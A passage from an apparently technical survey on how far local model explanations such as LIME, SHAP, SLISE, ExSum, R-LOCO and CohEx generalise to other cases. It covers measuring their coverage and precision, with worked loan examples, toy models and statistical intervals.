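Points in the same trust region should ideally have similar explanations. For 22 credit applicants, Dhurandhar and colleagues computed new LIME explanations for people inside and outside each region. Inside the region, the new explanations shared 85% of their five most important features with the original explanation, compared with 77% outside. The rank correlation of feature importance was 0.74 inside and 0.61 outside. Explanations inside the region were more alike, but many outside were also similar. The people outside were a random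 selection, so distance alone might account for the difference.

### Counting real points that the surrogate gets right

Instead of fitting a surrogate and then testing how far it extends, one can look for the surrogate that is accurate for the most real records. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, do this with a method called SLISE. It considers only linear models that match $f$ exactly at the explained point $x$. Leaving out some terms that favour small errors and few features, it looks for the $g$ that maximizes

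$$\big|\{\,i : |f(z_i)-g(z_i)|\le\varepsilon\,\}\big|,$$

the number of records $z_i$ for which the surrogate's error is at most $\varepsilon$.

The table shows how this differs from an ordinary fit for our applicant, who has a score of 630 and a risk of 0.80, and six others who want the same loan. It compares two lines through the applicant's point. The ordinary fit has the smallest total squared error, and the other line is within 0.05 of the model for as many people as possible.

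| Credit score | Model's risk | Least-squares line | Largest-subset line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| 640 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 650 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 660 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 700 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 710 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The least-squares line compromises between the two groups and is within 0.05 for only two people. The other line ignores the people with scores of 700 and above, and is accurate for the remaining four. (For a classifier, SLISE works with log-odds instead of probabilities.)

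Finding the largest subset is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case, and even getting close is hard. SLISE therefore starts with a smoother version of the problem and gradually makes it harder, using each solution as the starting point for the next, but it may still miss the best answer.

Björklund and colleagues define coverage as the share of records for which an explanation's prediction is within 0.1 of the model's, averaged over the explanations of all records. They compared SLISE with LIME, SHAP, a single linear model for the whole dataset, and a linear model with random weights. Where they tried several versions of LIME or SHAP, the table shows the highest figure.

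| Dataset | SLISE | SHAP | LIME | One model for all | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of cars | 34.7% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 34.4% | 3.1% |
| Particle jets, measurements | 74.3% | 27.4% | 41.1% | 73.9% | 16.1% |
| Film reviews | 32.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 70.0% | 32.0% | 16.0% | 37.9% | 24.7% |
| Particle jets, images | 39.9% | 27.6% | 26.2% | 24.5% | 25.2% |

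SLISE has the highest coverage on every dataset, as expected, because it is designed to maximize this kind of count. More surprisingly, the last two columns show that a single linear model covers almost as many records as SLISE for the cars and the jet measurements, and that random weights do about as well as LIME and SHAP for film reviews and jet images. SLISE's advantage over the single model is that it is exact for the explained record, while the single model is off by an average of 0.19 for the cars and 0.08 for the jet measurements. Much of the agreement that counts as coverage can be coincidence, as the random weights show, so a coverage figure of this kind needs a baseline.

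*SLISEMAP* (2022), which presents a method for fitting all the local models at once, sets the tolerance so that a single linear model covers 30% of the records, as a baseline. On four datasets, SLISE then covered 35% to 57%, SHAP 8% to 24% and LIME 9% to 27%. LIME and SHAP explanations therefore covered fewer records than the single linear model.

The likely reason is that LIME and SHAP learn from artificial neighbours. A model can behave arbitrarily on unrealistic inputs, and a surrogate fitted to that behaviour may transfer poorly to real records. Björklund and colleagues give the example of particle jets, where randomly changing a jet's measurements can produce a jet that violates the conservation of energy. The usual version of LIME also sorts feature values into bins, which further ties the explanation to the original record.

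SLISE ignores distance, so the records it covers can be anywhere in the dataset, and it can leave out a record right next to the explained one. If Ecertify's test was right, the explanation holds everywhere in its cube, but the cube may contain no real record except the one at its centre.

### Testing nearby explanations on a real point

The usual way to score an explanation method is to explain a real point and then test the explanation on generated points nearby. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, reverse the roles. They explain the generated points and test those explanations on the real one. The two measures are

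$$\mathrm{NF}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x')-g_x(x'))^2\big], \qquad \mathrm{MNF}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of real data and $N_x$ a distribution of points near $x$. NF stands for neighbourhood fidelity and MNF for mirrored neighbourhood fidelity. Despite the names, both measure error, so lower is better.

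Suppose the model gives a real applicant a risk of 0.62. We create five similar applicants, fit a surrogate to explain the prediction for each, and apply the five surrogates to the real applicant. They return 0.60, 0.61, 0.63, 0.66 and 0.75. The mean squared error is 0.0038, or a typical error of about 0.06. MNF averages the mean squared error over all real applicants. We could also count the surrogates that come within 0.05 of the model's prediction, here four of the five.

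The reversal matters most when features depend on one another. If real data lies on a thin curved sheet, nearly all random neighbours will fall off the sheet, where the model may behave erratically. An explanation gets a better NF score for fitting this behaviour. MNF still uses explanations generated for such neighbours, but evaluates them only on points that can occur.

MNF depends on how far away the neighbours are. In a wider neighbourhood, each explanation has to hold over a longer distance, which can increase its error. Li and colleagues trained neural networks on several regression datasets, fitted linear explanations to one half of the held-out records and tested them on the other half. As the neighbourhoods widened, the error on the first half rose steadily, but the error on the second half fell over some ranges. An explanation fitted to very few records may fit them perfectly and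 still be wrong about the next case, so the most local explanation is not always the most accurate for new cases nearby.

MNF describes a method rather than an individual explanation, so a low average doesn't show that a particular applicant's explanation is reliable or indicate how many cases it covers.

### From a region to a number of cases

A half-width gives little idea of how many cases a region contains. Suppose ten features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cube with a half-width of 0.1 spans a fifth of each feature's range. If it fits entirely within the data, it covers

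$$0.2^{10}\approx 0.0000001$$

of the points, or about one in ten million. With two features, the same half-width covers 4%. To match the 12% coverage of the loan rule in ten dimensions, a cube would need a half-width of 0.40 and would span 81% of every feature's range. We could hardly call that local.

Real features are seldom independent, and their dependence can change the count enormously. If all ten were copies of one measurement, the small cube would cover 20% of the points. The only reliable way to convert a trust region into coverage is to count the real records inside it. When counting records for explanation reuse, Dhurandhar and colleagues required only the most important 60% of a record's features to lie within the cube's limits. Their check suggested that fidelity usually stayed above the threshold, but this relaxed region is not the one Ecertify tested.

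Small regions are sometimes unavoidable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this for an example with three spheres, one inside another, around the same centre. The data is split equally among the spheres, whose radii are almost identical. The model returns +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball-shaped region and a linear classifier, which divides the space with a flat boundary. For any point on the outer sphere in $d$ dimensions (the proof assumes at least five), every such explanation has

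$$\text{a local loss of at least }\tfrac{1}{6}\quad\text{or a local mass of at most }3^{\,1-d}.$$

A straight line outwards from the centre crosses the three spheres in quick succession, and the correct answers are +1, −1 and +1. The classifier gives the same answer all three times, and so is wrong at least once, unless its flat boundary passes through the tiny gaps between the spheres there. The boundary can follow a gap only over a patch so small that the spheres look flat. An explanation with a local loss below 1/6 therefore covers at most one point in about 20,000 with ten features, and at most one in 1.2 billion with 20.

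The theorem shows that no method of fitting linear explanations can make them general in every case, but it depends on an example designed to be difficult. The model in that example is simple enough to describe in one sentence if the description can mention distance from the centre. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suspect that explanations of image classifiers are just as local in practice, since a map of the important pixels in one photograph is unlikely to suit another, but they did not measure this.

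The results for handwritten digits suggest that having many features is not enough to make linear explanations narrow. Each image has 784 pixels, yet SLISE's explanations came within 0.1 of the model's output for 70% of the images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the covered images don't have to fill a ball. The digits are also centred and scaled to the same size, so a given pixel means roughly the same thing in each image, which is rarely true of photographs.

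### What a reader can check without the model

A reader who has a surrogate and its trust region can check whether a new applicant's details fall within the region's limits. If the reader has only a count of accurately predicted points, they would have to run the model to find out whether the surrogate is accurate for that applicant. SLISE returns a list of the records for which its explanation is accurate, but a new applicant isn't on it. The lender could look for conditions that most of the listed records share, such as a credit score below 670, and publish those as the region. It would then have to measure precision again, because some applicants who meet the conditions will not be on the list.

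Koriche and colleagues offer a test that needs only the surrogate's weights. They convert every feature into a yes-or-no condition, coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and say that an explanation applies to everyone who gets the same surrogate output as the original applicant. In their example, the model sets an interest rate of 8%. The surrogate has a weight of −0.03 for a low debt ratio and −0.11 for a credit history of at least ten years. The applicant has a low debt ratio but a short history, so the surrogate gives −0.03 + 0.11 = 0.08. With these weights, only people with the same combination get 0.08, so a reader can check by hand whether the explanation applies to someone.

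They also prove a limit on how often such an explanation will mislead. For yes-or-no predictions, the share of exceptions among the points it applies to is at most

$$(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$$

times the surrogate's average error over the whole neighbourhood, where $k$ is the maximum number of features in the explanation. With two features, $\sigma=1$ and an average error of 0.02, at most 3.7% are exceptions, so the precision is at least 96%. This figure refers to the altered copies in the chosen neighbourhood, and the precision among real applicants could be lower.

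## Why coverage is hard to define for feature contributions

A linear surrogate becomes a claim about other cases once we specify the region it covers. Specifying a region is harder for feature contributions. In the first loan example, the applicant's credit score added 0.325 to the estimated risk and the loan amount added 0.175. Neither number comes with a condition that another applicant could meet or a distance within which it holds. It is also unclear which simple model is meant to imitate the complicated one, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note.

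SHAP does use a linear model, but its inputs are not other applicants. In the notation of Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, it is

$$g(S)=\phi_0+\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j,$$

where $S$ is the set of features we know, $\phi_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$, and $\phi_0$ is the average prediction. The inputs are therefore versions of one applicant's file with some entries hidden. When every entry is visible, $g$ equals the model's prediction for that applicant. No choice of $S$ produces a prediction for somebody else.

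### Three readings of the same contributions

A very small model shows the difficulty. It has two features, each equal to −1 or 1 with equal chance and independent of the other, and it returns their product, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. The average output is 0, and the output at (1, 1) is 1. If we know only that $x_1=1$, the expected output is still 0, because $x_2$ could be either value. The feature we reveal first therefore adds nothing, and the other adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

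$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12.$$

*InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that Shapley values divide the value of each interaction equally among the features that take part in it.

We can now try to count the points to which the explanation "½ and ½" applies. The answer depends on how we read it.

| Reading | Points it applies to | Points where it is true | Coverage | Precision |
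|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points with the same contributions have the same output | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | both | 50% | 100% |
| The model is $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ | all four | (1, 1) | 100% | 25% |
| $x_1=1$ raises the output | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 50% | 50% |

At (1, −1), for example, the output is −1 and both contributions are −½, so $x_1=1$ lowers the output there.

The contributions don't determine which reading is right, because different models can produce the same ones. The linear model $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ also has contributions of ½ and ½ at (1, 1), yet it disagrees with the product at the other three points. More generally, for any number $a$, a model that returns 1 at (1, 1), $a$ at both mixed points, and $-1-2a$ at (−1, −1) has contributions of ½ and ½ at (1, 1). Setting $a=-1$ gives the product, and setting $a=0$ gives the linear model.

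Contributions can mislead even about small changes to the point they explain. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of $f=X_1+2X_2X_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average 0. Each feature's contribution is 1. But setting $X_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 1, while setting either $X_2$ or $X_3$ to 0 lowers it by 2.

### Counting similar contributions as equal

The reading based on identical contributions has good coverage and no exceptions in this example, but a small change in the data can nearly halve its coverage. Suppose $x_2$ equals 1 for 51% of points instead of 50%. The contributions at (1, 1) become 0.51 and 0.49, and those at (−1, −1) become 0.49 and 0.51. They no longer match, so coverage falls from 50% to 25.5%, although the model is unchanged.

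Shapley values compare a point with the whole population, so data far from that point can change a feature's contribution. *VARSHAP* (2025) demonstrates this with two artificial datasets that differ far from the explained point but leave the model's behaviour near it unchanged. One feature's SHAP contribution was positive with the first dataset and negative with the second.

An obvious fix is to treat nearly equal contributions as the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues tried five ways of simplifying SHAP values on six datasets and estimated consistency, how often records with the same explanation have the same prediction. Their estimator gives a record a score of 0 if no other record in the sample has the same explanation. The table shows the results for Adult and Chess, a dataset of 28,056 records in 17 classes.

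| What is kept of the SHAP values | Adult, estimated consistency | Adult, unique explanations | Chess, estimated consistency | Chess, unique explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.02 | 98% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Two decimal places | 0.11 | 93% | 0.00 | 100% |
| One decimal place | 0.95 | 8% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Signs only | 0.68 | 44% | 0.33 | 2% |
| Order of the features | 0.15 | 89% | 0.32 | 15% |
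| Signs of the five largest | 0.89 | 15% | 0.35 | 6% |

On the Adult dataset, rounding contributions to one decimal place raised the estimate from 0.02 to 0.95. Almost no explanations recurred with exact values, and rounding created groups large enough to score without making the explanations more consistent. On Chess, every explanation was still unique after the same rounding. Keeping only the signs produced many repeats, but the estimate rose only to 0.33 because records with the same signs often fell into different classes. A score near zero can therefore reflect a lack of repeated explanations rather than real disagreement like that found on Chess.

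The true consistency of exact SHAP values is always 1, because identical contributions add up to the same prediction. This holds even for a model that assigned outputs at random and then kept them fixed, so perfect consistency is not evidence that an explanation describes a pattern. It also does not help someone with a new case, because they would have to run the model on that case to find out whether it has the same contributions.

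Rounding can only reduce the true consistency from 1, because the rounded contributions no longer determine the prediction. Dasgupta and colleagues round down, so each of the 14 contributions in the Adult dataset can lose almost 0.1. For two records with identical rounded values, the sums of their unrounded contributions could therefore differ by nearly 1.4.

The boundaries between rounded values are also arbitrary. In the 51% version of the small model, rounding down turns 0.51 and 0.49 into 0.5 and 0.4, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) still don't match. Rounding to the nearest tenth would make them match. Dasgupta and colleagues mention that two explanations could instead count as equivalent when they are within a chosen distance of each other. This avoids the boundaries, but coverage then depends on the distance.

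A more basic objection is that similar contributions are a poor test of similar behaviour. For a linear model with independent features, a feature with weight $w$ contributes

$$\phi_j=w\,(x_j-\text{average of }x_j).$$

Applicants with different incomes have different contributions, so if an explanation applied only to cases with exactly the same contributions, it would have almost no coverage, even though one short equation describes the model for everybody.

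LIME has a more natural grouping on tabular data. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that it gives the same explanation to any two records whose values fall into the same bins, so each combination of bins forms a region. This is true of the ideal version of LIME, but in practice its random sampling made every unrounded explanation on the Adult dataset unique. The region may also be very small when there are many features.

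### Stating a claim with its own conditions

Instead of asking where a list of contributions applies, we can write down the general claim we want to draw from it and test that. This is the approach of ExSum, with its measures of coverage, validity and sharpness. (Sharpness, the chance that a random contribution falls outside the claimed range, leaves out the exact value being tested, so that common values aren't penalised.)

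In the small model, we can use this to compare three claims about the contribution of $x_1$.

| Claim | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| If $x_1=1$, the contribution is ½ | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| If $x_1=1$, the contribution is between −½ and ½ | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| If $x_1=x_2$, the contribution is ½ | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The second claim is always valid because every contribution of $x_1$ lies in that range. The third succeeds because its condition includes the interaction. The contributions at (1, 1) don't show that the condition should be $x_1=x_2$, so finding it requires looking at other points.

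Zhou and colleagues wrote nine such claims for the language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Together the claims covered every word, and when several covered the same word, the one with the highest priority applied. On held-out sentences, their validity was 89.4% and their sharpness was 26.2%. At that sharpness, a random contribution would fall in the stated range about 74% of the time, so the claims were only modestly better than guessing.

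Contributions were much more regular for some groups of words than for others. The claim about strongly negative adjectives had a validity of 91.6% and a sharpness of 83.5%, but it covered only 3.2% of words. Stop words such as "the" and "of" made up 47.5% of words. A range from −0.05 to 0.05 was valid for only 64% of them, even though one would expect their contributions to be close to zero. For strongly positive words, the range had to run from 0.01 to 1 to reach about 90% validity, which means little more than that the contribution is positive.

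Zhou and colleagues also tested claims drawn from a handful of explanations. When they based general claims about positive words or stop words on ten sentences, only one of the methods they tried exceeded 80% validity. Writing a separate claim for each word found in 30 sentences produced more than 500 claims, which together covered less than 60% of the words in the evaluation set.

A claim can also relate one contribution to another. For a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, Zhou and colleagues claimed that a word appearing in both questions should have similar LIME contributions in each. When the model predicted that the questions differed, the two contributions were within 0.07 of each other about 90% of the time. When it predicted a match, the margin had to be 0.18 to reach the same percentage. This pattern holds across many sentences, but a search for identical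 explanations would miss it because the contributions vary from one sentence to the next.

Each set of claims took Zhou and colleagues about three hours of work, and they had to decide in advance which properties of words might matter. The claims also describe contributions rather than predictions, so a reader may know that an adjective will probably have a contribution below −0.06 and still not know what the model will predict for the sentence. Zhou and colleagues suspect that part of the difficulty lies in word-level contributions themselves, which cannot represent interactions between words.

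### Explaining groups of points

If contributions change because they compare each point with all the others, we can limit the comparison to a group. We can split the small model's inputs by the value of $x_1$. Where $x_1=1$, the model returns $x_2$. The contributions at (1, 1), recomputed using only that group, are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The linear function $x_2$ that they describe is correct at both points in the group, so the explanation has 50% coverage and 100% precision, and anyone can check whether a point is in the group.

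*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) reports the same effect in a larger example. At first, the Shapley values included only half of a feature's interaction with another feature, so the feature's slopes were 1.5 and −1.5 in two regions. Recomputing the Shapley values within each region gave slopes close to the true values of 3 and −3.

However, the contributions depend on which group we choose. Grouping by $x_2$ instead gives (1, 1) contributions of 1 and 0. Grouping the points where $x_1=x_2$ gives contributions of 0 and 0, because the output is always 1 in that group. A feature that defines the group can lose its contribution, so the explanation is incomplete unless it includes the group's conditions.

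Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give nearby points more weight in the comparison instead of drawing a boundary. In one of their examples, the model's behaviour changes where a feature crosses zero. Ordinary SHAP and LIME gave that feature the same contribution however far the point was from zero, while the neighbourhood version gave it a smaller contribution as the distance grew. But the width of the neighbourhood determines what the prediction is compared with, and it doesn't measure how far the resulting contributions hold. As the width approaches zero, so do all the contributions. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the contributions over a range of widths.

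#### R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, object that SHAP and LIME can give importance to features that play no part in a prediction. One of their models has independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. It returns $x_1+x_2$ when $x_6$ is at most 0, and $x_3+x_4$ otherwise. When the first four features are all 0.8 and $x_6$ is negative, the model adds only $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the Shapley contributions are 0.6 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.2 each for $x_3$ and $x_4$. Shapley contributions are averages over every order in which the features could be revealed. In half of these orders, $x_3$ is revealed before $x_6$, while there is still an even chance that the model will use $x_3$, so its contribution is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times0.8=0.2$.

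The R-LOCO method first scores every feature for every record by how much worse the prediction gets without that feature. It then groups records with similar scores and uses each group's average as the explanation for its members. A new record gets the explanation of the closest group. An explanation's coverage is therefore the share of records in its group.

Amoukou and Brunel tested this on three artificial models where they knew which features mattered at each point. The table shows how many of those features each method placed at the top of its ranking. They left out features like $x_6$ that only decide which formula applies.

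| Model | R-LOCO | Same scores for all records | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 97% | 50% | 41% | 53% |
| With squares and square roots | 86% | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| With interactions | 67% | 50% | 44% | 44% |

R-LOCO's advantage was smallest for the model with interactions. Its score on that model rose to 94% when the experimenters supplied the correct groups, so most of the errors came from the grouping. To describe the groups in readable terms, the experimenters trained a decision tree to predict which group a record belongs to. For the piecewise linear model, the tree split first on the sign of $x_6$. A lender could publish conditions like this one, but would have to measure how often they put an applicant in the right group.

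R-LOCO's scores have no sign. For the product $x_1x_2$, removing either feature makes the best guess 0, so the squared error is 1 at all four points. The points therefore get the same scores and form one group. The explanation "both features matter equally" then has 100% coverage and is always true, but it doesn't show whether $x_1=1$ raises or lowers the output.

Amoukou and Brunel discuss a variant of this example, $x_2$ multiplied by the sign of $x_1$, and propose adding the signed difference between the predictions with and without a feature. They write that this makes it easy to separate the cases where $x_1$ is negative from the rest. This works if $x_2$ is always positive, but if $x_2$ can take either sign, a point and its reflection through the origin, such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), still get identical scores. The signed version then separates high outputs from low ones, but not the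 regions where $x_2$ has opposite effects.

#### CohEx

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, also explain groups, which they call cohorts. They require a cohort's explanation to be the same for any two models that behave identically inside it. Computing ordinary SHAP values first and then averaging them within each cohort violates this requirement, because the values already contain information from outside the cohort.

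CohEx therefore alternates between two steps. It computes contributions for each record using only the records in its cohort, then redraws the cohorts to make the contributions within each more alike. Each cohort consists of the records closest to a chosen centre, so cohorts don't overlap. With $X_j$ for cohort $j$ and $\bar\phi_j$ for its average contributions, the quantity to reduce is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\sum_{x\in X_j}\big\|\phi(x;X_j)-\bar\phi_j\big\|^2,$$

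with a penalty for using too many cohorts. Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with three alternatives on a model that predicts bicycle rentals. VINE groups records by their contributions alone, REPID splits the data with a tree, and the third method forms cohorts without recomputing the contributions.

| Method | Spread within cohorts | Change when the model changes outside | Agreement between repeated runs |
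|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| No recomputation | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

CohEx's explanations depended much less on the model's behaviour elsewhere. But its cohorts varied a lot from run to run, so the same record could belong to a large cohort in one run and a small one in the next, which would change its explanation's coverage.

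A small spread also differs from high precision. To measure precision, we could count the members whose own contributions are within a set distance of the cohort's average, but Meng and colleagues report only average squared distances. The spread can even increase when a split makes the model simpler. For the product $x_1x_2$, the spread is 0.5 with everybody in one cohort. If we split by $x_1$, the model is linear in each half, but the recomputed contributions of $x_2$ are 1 and −1, and the spread rises to 1. The average contribution in each half is 0 for both features, even though $x_2$ is the only feature that affects the output there.

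### Averaging contributions over a dataset

Many tools average the contributions over all the data. For the product, the average contribution of each feature is 0, because the positive and negative values cancel. The usual remedy is to average the absolute values, which gives ½ for each feature. This correctly shows that both features matter, but it doesn't show that the effect of each depends on the other.

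*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) examined this practice of averaging, which is built into the standard SHAP software. All ten machine-learning developers interviewed for the paper used such averages in their work, for example to check whether a model relied on reasonable features. Some knew that an average can hide a feature that rarely matters but has a large effect when it does.

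Suppose one feature contributes 0.40 to the estimated risk of one applicant in 20 and nothing to the others, while another contributes 0.02 to everybody. Both contribute 0.02 on average. Okeson and colleagues suggest also looking at other statistics, such as the range between the highest and lowest contribution, which is 0.40 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The range shows that an explanation for one of the unusual applicants won't transfer to most others, but it doesn't identify the applicants to whom it would.

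Averaging over a neighbourhood loses less detail than averaging over everybody. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose this for measurements that fluctuate or contain errors. For example, a person's weight changes during the day, so an explanation of their predicted fitness level may be more useful if it describes a range of weights. The user can average over nearby weights while keeping age fixed. A wider range makes the explanation more stable but less close to the model's behaviour at the original point. At the widest setting, the result is the average over everybody.

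### Contributions as an account of one prediction

A defender of SHAP could reply that its contributions were never meant to apply to other cases. Okeson and colleagues note that SHAP was designed only for local explanations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as the narrow problem of dividing a single prediction among its features. They list five choices that determine what a contribution means, including what it means for a feature to be absent, what the prediction is compared with, and which distribution of altered inputs methods such as LIME use to define what counts as local. None of the five specifies a region where the resulting contributions must also hold for other points.

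On this view, "½ and ½" is a complete and correct account of why the output at (1, 1) is 1 when the average is 0. Low coverage is then not a fault, just as an itemised bill is correct even if no other customer owes the same amounts. This is a good defence of the numbers, but not of the conclusions people draw from them. Zhou and colleagues argue that people rarely study an explanation just to understand one input. They usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

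Contributions can support such conclusions if the reader knows enough about the model. Suppose we know that the small model returns only −1 or 1, and that each feature is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Eight such models return 1 at (1, 1), but only the product of the features has contributions of ½ and ½ there, so the explanation reveals the model's output at every other point. Without the restriction on outputs, infinitely many models remain possible, as we saw.

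*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that a similar contrast holds for decision trees. If the tree can have any depth, SHAP explanations, like anchors with exceptions, don't narrow down the possible combinations of predictions for new cases, even when the SHAP values are exact. They do narrow them down if the reader knows that the tree is shallow. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so a reader who knows nothing about the tree's depth can't solve the problem by collecting more.

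## Estimating and auditing coverage from a limited sample

A count is exact for the records in the sample but only an estimate for the population they came from. The loan rule would probably have had slightly different coverage and precision on a different sample of 1,000 applicants.

### How far to trust a count

In the first loan example, 120 of the 1,000 held-out applicants met the rule's conditions, and the model rejected 114 of them. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a share estimated from a random sample, shows how far these figures could be from the truth. If the share in the sample is $\hat p$ and the sample has $n$ records, the interval is

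$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval. If we drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The table also includes the earlier three-condition rule, which covered 40 applicants, all of whom the model rejected.

| Quantity | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
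|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, two conditions | 120 of 1,000 | 12% | 10.1% to 14.2% |
| Precision, two conditions | 114 of 120 | 95% | 89.5% to 97.7% |
| Coverage, three conditions | 40 of 1,000 | 4% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| Precision, three conditions | 40 of 40 | 100% | 91.2% to 100% |

The two-condition rule's precision is less certain than its coverage because the lender can estimate precision from only the 120 matching applicants, but coverage from all 1,000. The interval for precision is about twice as wide. The true share of exceptions could be as low as 2.3% or as high as 10.5%, so the lender can't tell from this sample whether the rule meets a 95% precision threshold.

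To estimate the precision to within about two percentage points, the lender would need roughly 460 matching applicants, or about 3,800 applicants in total, since 12% match. A rule with the same precision but only 1% coverage would need about 46,000, so narrow rules are harder to check even when they are just as precise. The three-condition rule has 100% precision in this sample, but its true precision could be 91%, so the sample doesn't prove that it is more precise than the shorter rule.

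A rule that matches no records in a sample of 1,000 may still have coverage above zero. The upper end of the interval is 0.4%, or 4,000 people in a population of a million.

### Why a chosen rule needs fresh data

The interval assumes that we chose the rule before looking at the data. Suppose a search tries 20 rules, each of which matches 120 applicants and has a true precision of 90%. A single rule has a 3.8% chance of appearing at least 95% precise by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one rule does so is 54%, and with 100 rules it is 98%. A search that keeps the best performer will often keep a lucky one, and that rule's measured precision on the same data will be too high.

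The remedy is to fix the rule and then evaluate it on records that were not used to choose it. If the lender chooses the rule on 500 applicants and it is right about 57 of the 60 matching applicants in the other 500, the interval for precision is 86.3% to 98.3%. This interval is wider than before because fewer records are left for the evaluation, but the search for a rule has not biased it.

A surrogate adds another source of uncertainty, because a different sample could produce different weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (Ahn, Grana and colleagues, 2023) measures this uncertainty when only a fixed set of inputs and outputs is available. The method fits a simple model to the records closest to the explained point, then refits it on random subsets of those records, for example 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range for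 each feature's importance. The paper avoids the term "confidence interval" because the simple model is an approximation, so the range need not contain the true value 95% of the time.

Ahn and colleagues use "coverage probability" to mean how often such a range contains the true value, not how many cases an explanation applies to. But one could also use their refitting procedure to study coverage in the sense used here, by counting how many cases in a separate set of records each refitted surrogate covers. If the result varied from 5% to 24%, a Wilson interval around any one of these figures would understate the uncertainty.

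### Scoring a whole explanation method

A method may produce thousands of different explanations, with few records to test each one. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore estimate the average quality across all of them. For each record in the sample, their estimator takes the record's explanation, finds the other records it applies to, and calculates the share that have the same prediction. It then averages these shares. A record scores zero if its explanation applies to no other record in the sample.

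In symbols, let $e(x_i)$ be the explanation for record $x_i$. Let $N_\pi$ be the number of sampled records to which explanation $\pi$ applies, and $N_{\pi,y}$ the number of these with prediction $y$. The estimate is

$$\widehat M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[N_{e(x_i)}>1\big]\,\frac{N_{e(x_i),f(x_i)}-1}{N_{e(x_i)}-1}.$$

Subtracting 1 removes the record itself, which always agrees with its own prediction. A rejected applicant who received the loan rule therefore contributes 113/119, or 0.95. The formula estimates sufficiency if "applies to" means that a record satisfies the explanation, and consistency if it means that the record received that explanation.

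If $m$ is the true value, the expected squared error has the limit

$$\mathbb E\big[(\widehat M-m)^2\big]\ \le\ \frac4n+\Big(\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}\Big)^2,$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the share of the population that receives explanation $\pi$ and $q(\pi)$ is the share to which it applies. The first term is ordinary sampling error. With 1,000 records it is 0.004, or a typical error of about 0.06. The second term comes from explanations that are too rare to appear twice. It shrinks quickly when each explanation applies to many records but stays close to 1 when almost every record has an explanation of its own.

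Rare explanations always push the estimate down. If a method's $K$ explanations are perfect, equally common and non-overlapping, the expected estimate is $1-(1-1/K)^{n-1}$ instead of 1.

| Number of different explanations | Expected estimate, 1,000 records | Expected estimate, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

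### Explanations seen only once

An explanation that applies to only one record in the sample can't be checked, because there is no second prediction to compare with the first. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no estimator can solve this problem. They consider an infinite set of inputs, half with each prediction. One method gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. Another pairs each input with one that has the opposite prediction and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample has no chance of including both members of a pair. Every explanation in the sample will therefore be different under either method, and it is impossible to tell from the sample which method was used.

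They also tested the estimator on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or not. Four methods each highlighted part of a review as the explanation. The table shows each method's average score over five samples of 1,000 reviews.

| What the method highlights | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| An anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
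| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Highlighting every word is perfectly faithful by definition, since two reviews with the same words must get the same prediction. But no two reviews in the samples had the same words, so this method scored lower than highlighting only the first word, which is close to choosing an explanation at random.

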